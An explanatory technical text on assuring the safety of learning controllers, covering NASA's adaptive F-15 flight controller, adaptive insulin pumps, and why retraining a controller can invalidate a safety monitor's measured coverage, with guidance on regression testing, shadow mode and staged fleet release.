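When a controller keeps learning in use, assessors have to approve a learning rule and its limits instead of a fixed controller. They need to know which parameters may change, how far and how fast, which data drive the changes, what pauses learning, and what the system returns to if learning goes wrong. If 1,000 vehicles in a fleet learn separately, they end up with 1,000 different controllers, and a good record for one is weaker evidence about the others.

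Testing every permitted combination of parameters is rarely possible. The pitch network in NASA's adaptive F-15 had only seven adjustable weights. Testing every combination of their lowest, middle and highest values would take 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, tests, which engineers would have to repeat at many speeds and altitudes.

Designers can make the task easier by keeping the learned part small and separate. According to SpaceNews, an earlier version of the F-15 system combined a network trained before flight with a separate component that stored corrections learned in the air. Learning in use is most valuable when a centrally released update would come too late, as with aircraft damage, or could not suit each individual, as with insulin dosing.

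### NASA's adaptive F-15

Damage can change an aircraft's handling within seconds. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center built the Intelligent Flight Control System to adapt to such changes and tested it on a heavily modified F-15.

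**What adapted.** Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. Each correction was a weighted sum of signals such as the pilot's command and the error, the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of an ideal reference aircraft. The software updated the weights 80 times a second:

rate of change of a weight = −G × (error × input signal + damping term)

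G sets the speed of learning, and the damping term restrains the growth of the weights.

The conventional controller, the reference aircraft, the networks' structure and the learning rule did not change in flight. Engineers capped each network weight and set dead zones, ranges of small error that the learning rule ignored. They set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres without a failure.

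Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) cite a proof in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the errors and network weights stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to overload an aircraft, and the networks ran on a single research computer with no backup. The team worried most about a hardover, a sudden extreme command that persists. They simulated one at every half-second of each test manoeuvre (40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre) and checked whether loads on the airframe stayed below 80 per cent of the design limit.

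The first monitor failed this kind of test. It disengaged the networks when a measurement such as acceleration left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, it acted at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it never acted because sideways acceleration stayed just within the limit. The monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the constraint set, not whether it was about to leave.

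Its replacement, the floating limiter, puts a moving window around each network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow, but the window drifts slowly. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows it to the window's speed and pauses the network's learning. Without that pause, the error would persist and drive the weights higher. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

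*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a series of flights with a simulated jam of the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response but did not consistently improve the ratings. One pilot rated roll control at 7 in two of his three tests because his corrections set off a rolling oscillation.

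The engineers traced the oscillation to one weight in the pitch network. According to their model, a larger weight in the roll network would have stopped it. That weight did not change because the roll errors were all inside the dead zone, the limit that kept the network from overreacting to small errors.

The pilots were learning too. One pilot rated the jammed tail 6 and 5 on his first attempt without adaptation, and 3 and 3 on a later flight. Using only his first attempt as the baseline would have meant attributing his improvement to the networks.

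In other flights, the team made the aircraft less stable in pitch. At the largest setting flown with adaptation, the networks raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees. Phase margin is a measure of how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. But the networks' weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its cap. Bosworth warns that further adaptation could eventually make the control loop excite vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule reduced the tracking error but had no measure of stability margin, so it could use up that margin while improving tracking.

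### Insulin pumps that adapt to the wearer

Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump worn on the body and linked to a glucose sensor. It changes its dose every five minutes but updates its learned baseline, the Adaptive Rate, much less often, each time the wearer replaces the disposable pump, or Pod. The algorithm calculates the new baseline from the insulin the person has actually received. In Omnipod's example, a man uses 50 units a day. The algorithm assigns half of that, 25 units, to background insulin and leaves the rest for doses he requests at meals, so his baseline is about 1 unit an hour.

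The dosing method and its limits stay fixed. Automatic delivery cannot exceed four times the Adaptive Rate, about 4.2 units an hour for this man. The limit is tighter for the first Pod because the algorithm has no history to use. According to the user guide on FCC.report, the pump always pauses when the sensor reads below 60 milligrams per decilitre (3.3 millimoles per litre). If sensor data stop for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than a pre-programmed background rate.

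The main cap changes as the controller learns a new baseline. If the man's daily total rises to 60 units, his baseline becomes 1.25 units an hour and the cap rises to 5. A cap set as a multiple of a learned value limits sudden changes but not slow drift, so assessors also need evidence that the baseline itself stays reasonable.

The main evidence came from a trial described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The trial followed 240 people aged 6 to 70 through two weeks of their usual treatment and 13 weeks with the pump. A Pod lasts at most three days, so each person went through about 30 updates, or more than 7,000 in all. The trial therefore tested the learning rule on many people whose baselines differed and changed over time.

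Time in the target glucose range rose from 52.5 to 68 per cent in children and from 64.7 to 73.9 per cent in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low glucose, which the FDA did not attribute to automated delivery, and one had a dangerous shortage of insulin after a suspected failure at the infusion site. The trial had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from closer attention to treatment. It covered only about 60 person-years, too little to measure rare harms.

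Changes to the fixed part went through a separate approval. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer sought a new clearance to offer a lower glucose target of 100 milligrams per decilitre, using simulations and records from 32,332 users. The pump could update a wearer's baseline every three days without a new clearance because the original approval covered that process.

The iLet, another insulin system, relies more on learning. It starts from the user's body weight and needs no other dosing settings, according to the FDA. The user announces a meal and its approximate size, and the algorithm learns how much insulin to give. Patients and doctors don't have to set doses, but they also have fewer settings against which to check what the algorithm has learned.

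### Signs of trouble

As a controller learns to act safely, it should need less correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily early in training and much less later. If the filter intervenes more often after an update, the controller may have become worse, or the vehicle may have moved to busier streets. Counting interventions per 1,000 approaches to a stopped obstacle, instead of per kilometre, helps to distinguish these causes.

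The count matters because the safeguard can hide the damage. With the safeguard on, even Hamilton and colleagues' badly trained pendulum controllers completed all 200 steps of every run.

**Operating close to the boundary.** A penalty for interventions gives a controller no reason to stay further inside the safe set than it must. The delivery vehicle might learn to approach every obstacle with only a few centimetres to spare. Its intervention count would be low, but slightly worn brakes could then cause a collision. Engineers should therefore record the spare gap at every step and check whether it shrinks from one version to the next. Rapidly alternating commands can also be a sign that the controller keeps pushing against the limit. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 1 to 10, their drone's commands changed about half as fast.

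A safeguard changes the records the controller learns from. If the delivery vehicle's log shows 1,000 safe stops but doesn't show that the safeguard made 50 of them, retraining will treat the controller's proposals in those 50 cases as successes. Deleting the 50 cases is no better, because those are the ones the controller most needs to learn from. The log should contain the proposed command, the executed command and which part of the system was in control.

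Insulin records have a similar weakness, because the insulin a person received may differ from what they needed. If the man who needs 50 units a day skips some mealtime doses and his recorded total falls to 40, the algorithm sets his background insulin at 20 units instead of 25. Omnipod warns of this effect. A dose limit can add to the effect, because any insulin it withholds also lowers the total used for the next update.

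## Working out what a model change invalidates

Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers retrain its learning controller on six months of new driving data but don't change the safeguard, sensors or brakes. They have a proof of the safe set, brake tests, a coverage figure and an accident rate, all from before the retraining, and must decide which of these still apply.

Hobbs and colleagues hold that the safety verification need not be repeated after a model change. They say the wish to update complex software quickly is one reason safeguards have become popular. They still want some confidence in the controller itself but do not specify how much.

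Some in the aviation industry have hoped for more than Hobbs and colleagues claim. According to Cofer, the goal behind ASTM F3269, an industry standard for safeguards on drones, was for the FAA to let operators change a drone's complex software, "with its associated avionics equipment and sensors", without recertifying the aircraft. A safeguard doesn't need to account for how the controller works, but it depends on the sensors that supply its own data.

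Terrosi and colleagues hold that every change to the controller invalidates the coverage estimate, and conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after each change. They acknowledge that this takes far more work than assessing each part separately.

### Why separate assessment is attractive

A hazard here is a situation in which the controller, acting alone, would cause an accident. The accident rate is the hazard rate × (1 − coverage), by the coverage formula.

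Suppose the delivery vehicle must have no more than one accident per 10 million kilometres. If the controller produces one hazard every 100,000 kilometres and the monitor covers 99 per cent of them, the vehicle just meets the target. Engineers would need about a million kilometres of driving to observe ten hazards, and they could measure coverage in simulation. They would need about 100 million kilometres to observe ten accidents directly.

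Multiplying the hazard rate by (1 − coverage) is correct for any one controller, but it can give a wrong answer when the two values come from different versions. Terrosi and colleagues call it an "illusory" solution to measure only the hazard rate again after retraining and reuse the old coverage.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the theory for software in general. They considered a main program and a checker that looks for errors in the program's results, and showed that the checker's coverage can be defined only for a specified program or population of programs.

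One of their examples is a program that computes sines, with a checker that rejects any result above 1 because no sine is larger. Suppose the program's only bug makes it return 1.3 for some inputs. The checker catches every failure, so its coverage is 100 per cent. A programmer then fixes that bug but introduces another, which makes the program return 0.4 instead of 0.8. Coverage is now zero, although the checker has not changed.

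Popov and Strigini show that a change in the program or in its inputs can change coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but argue that an old estimate is of little use unless someone can justify a limit on how much the true coverage has changed.

### The simulated-car experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens with a learning controller. They trained a single neural network by reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five checkpoints during training, producing five controllers, C1 to C5.

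The monitor used no machine learning and had its own lidar. It compared two successive scans to track objects and estimate their relative speed, and it triggered emergency braking when the car was too close to an object to delay braking further.

The team chose 150 starting points in the simulated town and gave each a random route through 15 other places. They combined every route with four traffic conditions and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. The default condition had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

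Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor on, rather than driving the route again, because an early false alarm on a new drive could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. For the same reason, they recorded the monitor's alarms but disabled its brakes until two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor then braked and the car avoided the crash, they counted the crash as prevented.

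Training made the controller much safer on its own. In default traffic, its crash rate fell from 0.95 per kilometre for C1 to 0.29 for C5, although C3 was worse than C2. Coverage fell from 76 to 57 per cent. C2 and C5 were the two best controllers, and they compare as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
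| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every condition, C5 was safer than C2 when both ran alone but less safe when both ran with the monitor. The reversal was largest with doubled vehicle traffic, where C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more often with it.

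Averaged over the four conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose 13 per cent, from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who combined C5's hazard rate with C2's coverage would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low, and would have expected the update to reduce the crash rate by about 30 per cent.

The opposite can also happen. When vehicle traffic was doubled, C4 crashed slightly more often than C3 without the monitor (0.79 against 0.76 crashes per kilometre) but slightly less often with it (0.213 against 0.220).

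*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes two measures that make such changes visible. "Safety gain" compares a model with and without its monitor, and "residual hazard" compares the monitored model with an ideal one. For crash rates in doubled vehicle traffic, the safety gain fell from 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.31 with C5, while the residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Both measures describe a particular pair of model and monitor, so a new model needs new measurements.

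### Limits of the experiment

The simulated car was very unsafe. Even with the monitor, C5 crashed about once every 6 kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature car because it crashed often enough for them to count the crashes, and they do not suggest that their numbers apply to real vehicles. The experiment shows that a safety argument cannot rest on the assumption that these reversals are rare or impossible, though, as Terrosi and colleagues say, it does not show whether they are common or rare in practice.

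The five controllers also came from successive stages of training, and the team recommends repeating the training to find out how often coverage falls. They give no confidence intervals. Each controller drove 600 trips in each traffic condition, so each crash rate is based on at most 600 crashes, and the 4 per cent difference in default traffic could easily be chance. The fall in coverage from 76 to 57 per cent is much too large to be chance if most trips ended in a crash.

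The experiment also left out accidents caused by the monitor. False alarms occurred in 0.4 to 1 per cent of simulation steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. On a real road, each could have made the car brake unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues point out that false alarms could be another way for a better controller to make a vehicle less safe. The controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking.

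The monitor reduced crashes for every controller. When both had the monitor, C5 was also safer than C1 in all four conditions, so training improved the whole car over the long run, although one stretch of training did not.

### How the mix of hazards changes the result

Suppose the delivery vehicle's monitor misses 5 per cent of easy hazards, such as a parked lorry, and 50 per cent of hard ones, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a van. Over a given distance, the old controller produces ten hazards and the retrained one produces three:

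| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Expected accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 | 1 | 9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 90.5% |
| Retrained | 1 | 2 | 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.05 | 65% |

The controller produces 70 per cent fewer hazards, but the vehicle has about 10 per cent more accidents. Using the old coverage, engineers would have expected only 0.285 accidents. The monitor handles each type of hazard as well as before, but a larger share of the hazards are now of types it handles less well.

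The increase comes entirely from the second hard hazard. If retraining had removed eight easy hazards and left the hard one, the expected number of accidents would have fallen to 0.55 and coverage to 72.5 per cent. Lower coverage after an update therefore does not necessarily mean that the vehicle has become less safe.

With several types of hazard, the formula becomes:

accident rate = sum, over all types, of (rate of that type × (1 − coverage of that type))

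If no type becomes more frequent and the monitor's coverage of each type does not fall, no term in the sum grows. The accident rate then cannot rise unless the monitor itself causes more accidents.

Popov and Strigini give a similar condition for individual demands. A change to a program is guaranteed in advance not to make the whole system worse only if it corrects some failures and causes no failures on demands the program previously handled correctly. Even a bug fix can violate this condition, as in the sine example.

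It is hard to show that a retrained network meets its safety requirements. Retraining can improve how the network handles parked lorries but introduce a new mistake around cyclists. The team would have to show that the rare, hard hazards have not become more frequent, and it has the least data on those.

The hazard types also have to be narrow enough to reveal changes in the monitor's coverage. Suppose the old controller approaches parked vehicles at 8 metres per second and the new one at 12. On a dry road, the vehicle needs 8.5 metres to stop safely at the old speed and 17.3 at the new one. If the monitor reliably detects obstacles only within 15 metres, it leaves enough room to stop at the old speed but not at the new one. A log that counts both cases as "parked vehicle ahead" would show no change in the number or type of hazards, even though the monitor no longer reliably covers them.

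Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the problem worse. It might, because a controller that is penalized for each intervention learns to avoid the hazards the monitor detects but learns nothing from the penalty about those the monitor misses. Nobody has yet tested this in their set-up.

### Mistakes in estimating coverage

Coverage is easy to miscalculate, even for a single version. Engineers often divide driving into categories, measure coverage in each, and average the results, weighted by how often each category occurs. Popov and Strigini show that this gives the wrong answer if the controller fails more often in some categories than in others.

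Suppose the delivery vehicle meets equal numbers of demands on open roads and at junctions:

| | Controller fails | Monitor covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1 in 1,000 demands | 99% of failures |
| Junction | 9 in 1,000 demands | 50% of failures |

The controller fails on 5 in 1,000 demands on average. Nine tenths of those failures happen at junctions, where the monitor is weak, so the true coverage is 55 per cent and there are about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 demands. Using the simple average of the two coverage figures, 74.5 per cent, would underestimate the accident rate at about 1.3 per 1,000 demands (0.005 × 0.255).

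In Popov and Strigini's formula, the difference is a covariance, which measures whether coverage tends to be high or low where the controller often fails:

accident probability = average failure probability × (1 − average coverage) − covariance

In this example the covariance is negative, so leaving it out makes the vehicle look safer than it is. With another controller it could be positive. Retraining can change the covariance even if the average failure probability stays the same.

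Injecting artificial faults into the controller can mislead in a similar way. Popov and Strigini accept the method for some hardware faults. For example, engineers can test a computer's protection against cosmic radiation by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults become more frequent but the mix of fault types stays the same, so the measured coverage should apply to normal use, unless faults arrive so quickly that they overlap.

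Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that artificial software faults resemble real ones, and a learning controller's mistakes are closer to software faults than to radiation damage. Jäger and colleagues measured how well their robot's safeguard recovers when its steering commands are reversed. The safeguard's coverage may be quite different for other kinds of mistake, such as a network overlooking a cyclist.

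Small errors matter most when coverage is high. If coverage falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent and the hazard rate stays the same, accidents double. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, models motorway driving in which a hazard arises about 200 times an hour. Even if the vehicle detects every hazard, a one-in-a-million chance that a detected hazard still ends in an accident gives about a 0.8 probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours. In his models, the reliability of the safety monitor affects vehicle safety more than any other factor he examined.

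### What a proof carries over

If a safeguard covers every hazard, (1 − coverage) is zero and the mix of hazards no longer matters. Hobbs and colleagues have this case in mind, with a proof that covers every command the controller could give.

Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had no such proof, and it failed to prevent between 24 and 46 per cent of crashes. Their experiment does not contradict Hobbs and colleagues, but it shows what can go wrong when engineers treat a measured average as a worst-case guarantee.

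However, the proof has its own conditions. Retraining the controller leaves these conditions unchanged but can affect how often violating one leads to an accident.

For example, the delivery vehicle's safe set assumes that the measured gap is wrong by at most 0.5 metres. Suppose the sensor occasionally overestimates the gap by 1 metre. The old controller usually starts slowing with 3 metres to spare, so the error does no harm. The new controller drives at 10 metres per second right up to the edge of the safe set and relies on the safeguard to brake. When the sensor reports 12.5 metres, the true gap is 11.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2 metres per second.

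With either controller, the vehicle will not hit a fixed obstacle if the error is at most 0.5 metres. But sensor errors cause collisions more often with the new controller, so a team that measured this collision rate with the old one has to measure it again.

A system can check some of these conditions while it runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer that uses two monitors. One checks the controller's commands, and the other checks whether the machine moves as the model in the proof predicts. If the delivery vehicle slowed at only 4 metres per second squared under full braking, the second monitor would detect the mismatch, but perhaps only after the vehicle had started an emergency stop.

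Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to combine proof and measurement. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. One is complex and probably has faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. The other is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. They show that:

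probability of system failure on a demand ≤ probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

Suppose the learning controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and assessors put the probability that the safeguard has any fault at 1 in 100. The vehicle then fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect safeguard fails every time the controller does. The bound therefore does not depend on which mistakes the controller makes, so it avoids the problem with coverage.

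After retraining, the team would have to measure the controller's failure probability again but could keep the 1 in 100 for the safeguard. The result is cautious because it credits the safeguard with only a 100-fold reduction in failure probability, however good the safeguard is. Assessors who are unsure of both numbers also have to consider whether their doubts are connected. The claim of perfection has to cover everything the safeguard relies on. It may be plausible for 32 lines of monitor code, but much less so for a lidar detector that has to recognise obstacles in snow.

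### Tracing evidence to its assumptions

To find out what a change affects, engineers need to know which assumptions each piece of evidence relies on. Hobbs and colleagues recommend recording these as assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. In the delivery vehicle, for example, the sensor's contract guarantees an error of at most 0.5 metres. The proof that the vehicle stops in time relies on this guarantee and on similar ones for the monitor and the brakes.

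The controller's contract should require as little of the controller as possible. If the team uses the 12.5-metre stopping condition, it must check that each retrained version does not speed up during the delay. If it uses the 13.4-metre condition, no future update needs that check.

If new brakes slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second squared, the old safe set is still valid, because the proof assumed at least 5. The set is now more cautious than necessary, since the vehicle needs 10.8 metres to stop instead of 12.5. If the brakes slow it by only 4.6, the proof no longer applies until engineers recompute the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that updating is easier for a safeguard that simulates its fallback manoeuvre, because only the simulation's parameters have to change. Engineers still need tests to show that the new parameters are correct.

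Stronger brakes also affect measured rates. The vehicle may avoid more obstacles, but the car behind has less time to react to a needless stop.

The effect of a new sensor depends on which part of the system uses it. A new camera that only the controller uses has much the same effect as retraining, and usually requires retraining too. A new lidar for the monitor can change the error bound, the delay and the detection distance. The proof of the switching logic still holds, but it now relies on values that nobody has checked.

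**New operating areas.** The software may stay the same when the operating area changes. Popov recommends estimating a separate accident rate for each set of operating conditions and weighting it by the share of driving done in those conditions. If the delivery vehicle has 1 accident per million kilometres on dry roads and 5 on wet ones, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in a town where 10 per cent of the driving is on wet roads, and 3 in a town where half of it is.

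This calculation can reuse the old rates only if wet roads in the new town resemble those in the old town. Popov also shows that a fleet's predicted accident rate can rise even when the fleet has had no accidents, because it has started to drive more in conditions where little testing was done. An overall rate for the fleet would not show this rise.

The table shows the effect of each change on its own. When a new sensor also requires retraining, both rows apply. "Void" means the old result no longer counts as a measurement or proof for the changed system, although old records may still carry some statistical weight.

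| Change | Proof that the safeguard keeps the vehicle safe | Measured rates | Other evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Holds if the new version keeps every promise the proof relies on | Hazard rate, coverage and accident rate all void | False-alarm rate; any monitor that uses the controller's outputs or was trained on its errors |
| New sensor for the monitor | Void until engineers confirm the error bound, delay and detection distance; the proof of the switching logic still holds | Coverage and accident rate void; hazard rate also void if the controller uses the sensor | False-alarm rate; tests for faults that could disable the controller and monitor together |
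| New brakes | Holds if they are at least as strong and as fast as the proof assumes; otherwise void until engineers recompute the safe set | All void, because the same commands now move the vehicle differently | Recovery tests from the edge of the safe set; risk of a collision from behind |
| New operating area | Holds only where the assumed operating conditions hold | Overall rates void; rates for individual conditions can be reweighted if the conditions match | Check for hazards that the safety rules do not cover; false-alarm rate |

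## Testing the changed version

Retraining the delivery vehicle's controller voids its measured hazard rate, coverage and accident rate, so the team needs new evidence before it releases the new version. It can gather this in five steps, starting with the ones that are cheap and put nobody at risk:

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
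| 1. Repeat fixed scenarios | Old faults that have returned, and new failures in known situations | Situations nobody has written down | A dangerous failure in a scenario the old version passed |
| 2. Replay recorded operation | Changed commands in real situations | The effects of those commands | An unsafe command where the old version gave a safe one |
| 3. Test controller and safeguard together | Crashes the safeguard no longer prevents, false alarms, oscillating control | Errors in the simulator, and the reactions of real road users | A higher accident rate for the pair, or a broken condition of the safety proof |
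| 4. Run the new version beside the old one, without control | Late or unsafe commands under current conditions | Situations that only the new version's driving would create | Missed deadlines, or more commands that the safeguard would override |
| 5. Release to part of the fleet | Effects of the new version's own driving on real roads | Rare accidents | An accident or near miss that the new version caused, or a clear rise in interventions |

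### Repeating fixed scenarios

Software engineers call the first step regression testing. The team keeps a set of scenarios that every version must handle, such as approaching the parked lorry at several speeds on dry and wet roads, and adds one each time it finds a fault.

The team needs to run each scenario in the set more than once if the simulated traffic or sensor noise varies between runs. A version that fails a scenario one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row. The team would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It should also hide some scenarios from the developers, who may otherwise tune the controller to pass them.

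### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios, and the new version corrects 60 of those failures but fails 20 scenarios that the old one passed. The total falls to 60 failures. Researchers who study model updates call each of the 20 new failures a negative flip, so the negative flip rate is 0.2 per cent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this rate to measure the damage an update does.

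The 20 new failures may all occur in one kind of situation. If the set has 50 scenarios in which a cyclist emerges from behind a van, and the old version failed two of them, the new version could fail 22. Its overall failure rate would fall from 1 to 0.6 per cent, but its failure rate with these cyclists would rise from 4 to 44 per cent. Retraining can do this because the same weights affect the network's response to many situations. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports editing experiments in which an update changed little on average but completely changed the model's behaviour in one category.

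The team should compare the versions scenario by scenario and category by category. It also needs a sound rule for deciding what counts as worse. A common rule is to release the update unless the tests find a statistically significant deterioration. With little data, almost no difference is significant, so this rule makes it easier for a team to release an update if it tests less. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a tolerance set in advance.

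Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 categories and 512 examples in each. The update was worse than the old version by 0.022 in one category, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.02, and better in the rest. The first rule released it in 99.7 per cent of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6 per cent. The first rule also lets through large drops when measurements are noisy. In another example, where the true drop was four times the tolerance, the first rule would release the update 56 per cent of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1 per cent.

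The stricter rule also rejects good updates when data are scarce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time, even when further training had raised average accuracy. If both versions score the same in one category, the paper's general-purpose bound requires about 15,000 scenarios in that category to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at most 2 percentage points worse. Other valid tests can require fewer.

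Retraining until a version passes weakens any acceptance rule. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data without correcting for the number of attempts, at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. With the correction, the figure fell to 3 per cent. In their procedure, a failed test ends the attempt and the old version stays in service. A repaired candidate needs new test data, unless the team planned for repeated attempts from the start.

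### Replaying recorded operation

In replay, the new version receives sensor data recorded on real journeys, and the team compares its commands with those of the old version. The recordings contain situations that nobody would have thought to write into a scenario. At ten commands a second, 1,000 hours of driving gives 36 million comparisons. If the versions differ substantially on one command in 10,000, engineers have 3,600 differences to examine. They can start with the commands the safeguard would have overridden.

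A recording does not react to the new commands. If the new version had accelerated the vehicle by 0.5 metres per second squared more than the old one, the vehicle would have been 4 metres further forward after four seconds, but the replayed images would still show the view from the old position. Replay can therefore show that a command has changed, but the team needs a simulator or a test track to find out how the change affects what happens next. Recordings are also of little use if the new version needs a sensor that the old vehicles did not carry.

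### Testing the controller with its safeguard

The third step tests the controller and monitor together, because testing the controller alone can make the wrong version look better, as it would have with Terrosi and colleagues' controllers C2 and C5.

The team runs each simulated journey with and without the safeguard, and counts crashes, interventions and false alarms. It also checks that the new version meets every assumption about the controller that the safety proof relies on. A version that violates one fails this step even if it never crashes.

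To show with 95 per cent confidence that the safeguard prevents at least 99 per cent of crashes, the team must test it on about 300 hazards, and it must handle all of them. A controller that produces one hazard every 100,000 kilometres would have to drive about 30 million simulated kilometres to produce that many. The team can reach 300 sooner by simulating mostly difficult situations, but it then has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use.

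Tests with a real vehicle on a closed track check the simulator's assumptions about delays, braking and sensor errors. They cannot cover many situations, so their main use is to show whether the simulator is accurate enough to trust.

### Running the new version without control

Next, the team runs the new version in shadow mode on working vehicles. The new software receives live data but does not control the vehicles, as when Simplex changed controllers.

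Shadow mode tests the new version in current weather and traffic, with current sensor wear, and on the computer that will run it. A larger network might increase the delay before braking from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would then travel an extra half-metre before braking, and the proof of its stopping distance would no longer apply, even if every command were correct. Running both versions on one processor can slow them down, so the team may need a second computer to measure the delay fairly.

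In shadow mode, the old version still controls the vehicle and therefore determines what it encounters. If the old version approaches parked vehicles at 8 metres per second and the new version would approach at 12, the trial never tests how the new version behaves at 12. A long shadow trial in which the new version issues no bad commands is therefore weaker evidence than the same distance driven under its control.

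### Releasing to part of the fleet

Suppose the team installs the new version on 50 vehicles, each of which drives 100 kilometres a day for 30 days. Together they cover 150,000 kilometres. If they have no accidents, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below about one in 50,000 kilometres. The vehicle's target is one in 10 million kilometres, which is 200 times stricter.

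Interventions are frequent enough to give an earlier warning. If the old version needs the safeguard once every 1,000 kilometres, the team would expect about 150 interventions in the trial. If interventions are independent, chance alone would rarely push the count above 175, so a count of 200 would be a reason to stop the trial. The vehicles on the new version have to drive the same kinds of route as the rest of the fleet, because a difference in traffic could produce the same rise.

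Take-overs by human safety drivers are harder to interpret. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that drivers who trust an improved vehicle may pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. The number of take-overs could then fall even as the risk increases.

The old version has to remain ready to install, and before the trial starts, the team should set the limits that would trigger a return to it. The team also has to check that the old version still works with any maps or other software that have changed since.

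### When a release fails to fix a hazard

A release that corrects a known fault needs the same five steps. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, because it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

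In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles because it could let them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had released an update in November meant to fix the problem, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations afterward. To test such a fix, a team would need many variations on the reported incidents, with the vehicle approaching from different directions and the bus starting to flash its lights at different moments.

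### Reusing an earlier proof about the network

All five steps examine a sample of situations. Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove a statement about every input in a stated range:

for every input x in the permitted range, the output f(x) is in the safe range

Such a proof applies to one set of weights, so retraining voids it. Redoing the whole proof can take a long time, so incremental verification methods try to reuse parts of the old one.

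One way to prove a network safe is to calculate, layer by layer, a set that contains every value each layer can produce. The proof succeeds if the last set lies within the safe range. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse these sets after the network changes. They check whether each new layer still maps the old set before it into the old set after it. They can check the layers in parallel, and if every layer passes, the new network is safe. If a layer fails, they calculate a larger set for it and continue through the later layers until an old set contains the result again. If none does, they have to verify the whole network.

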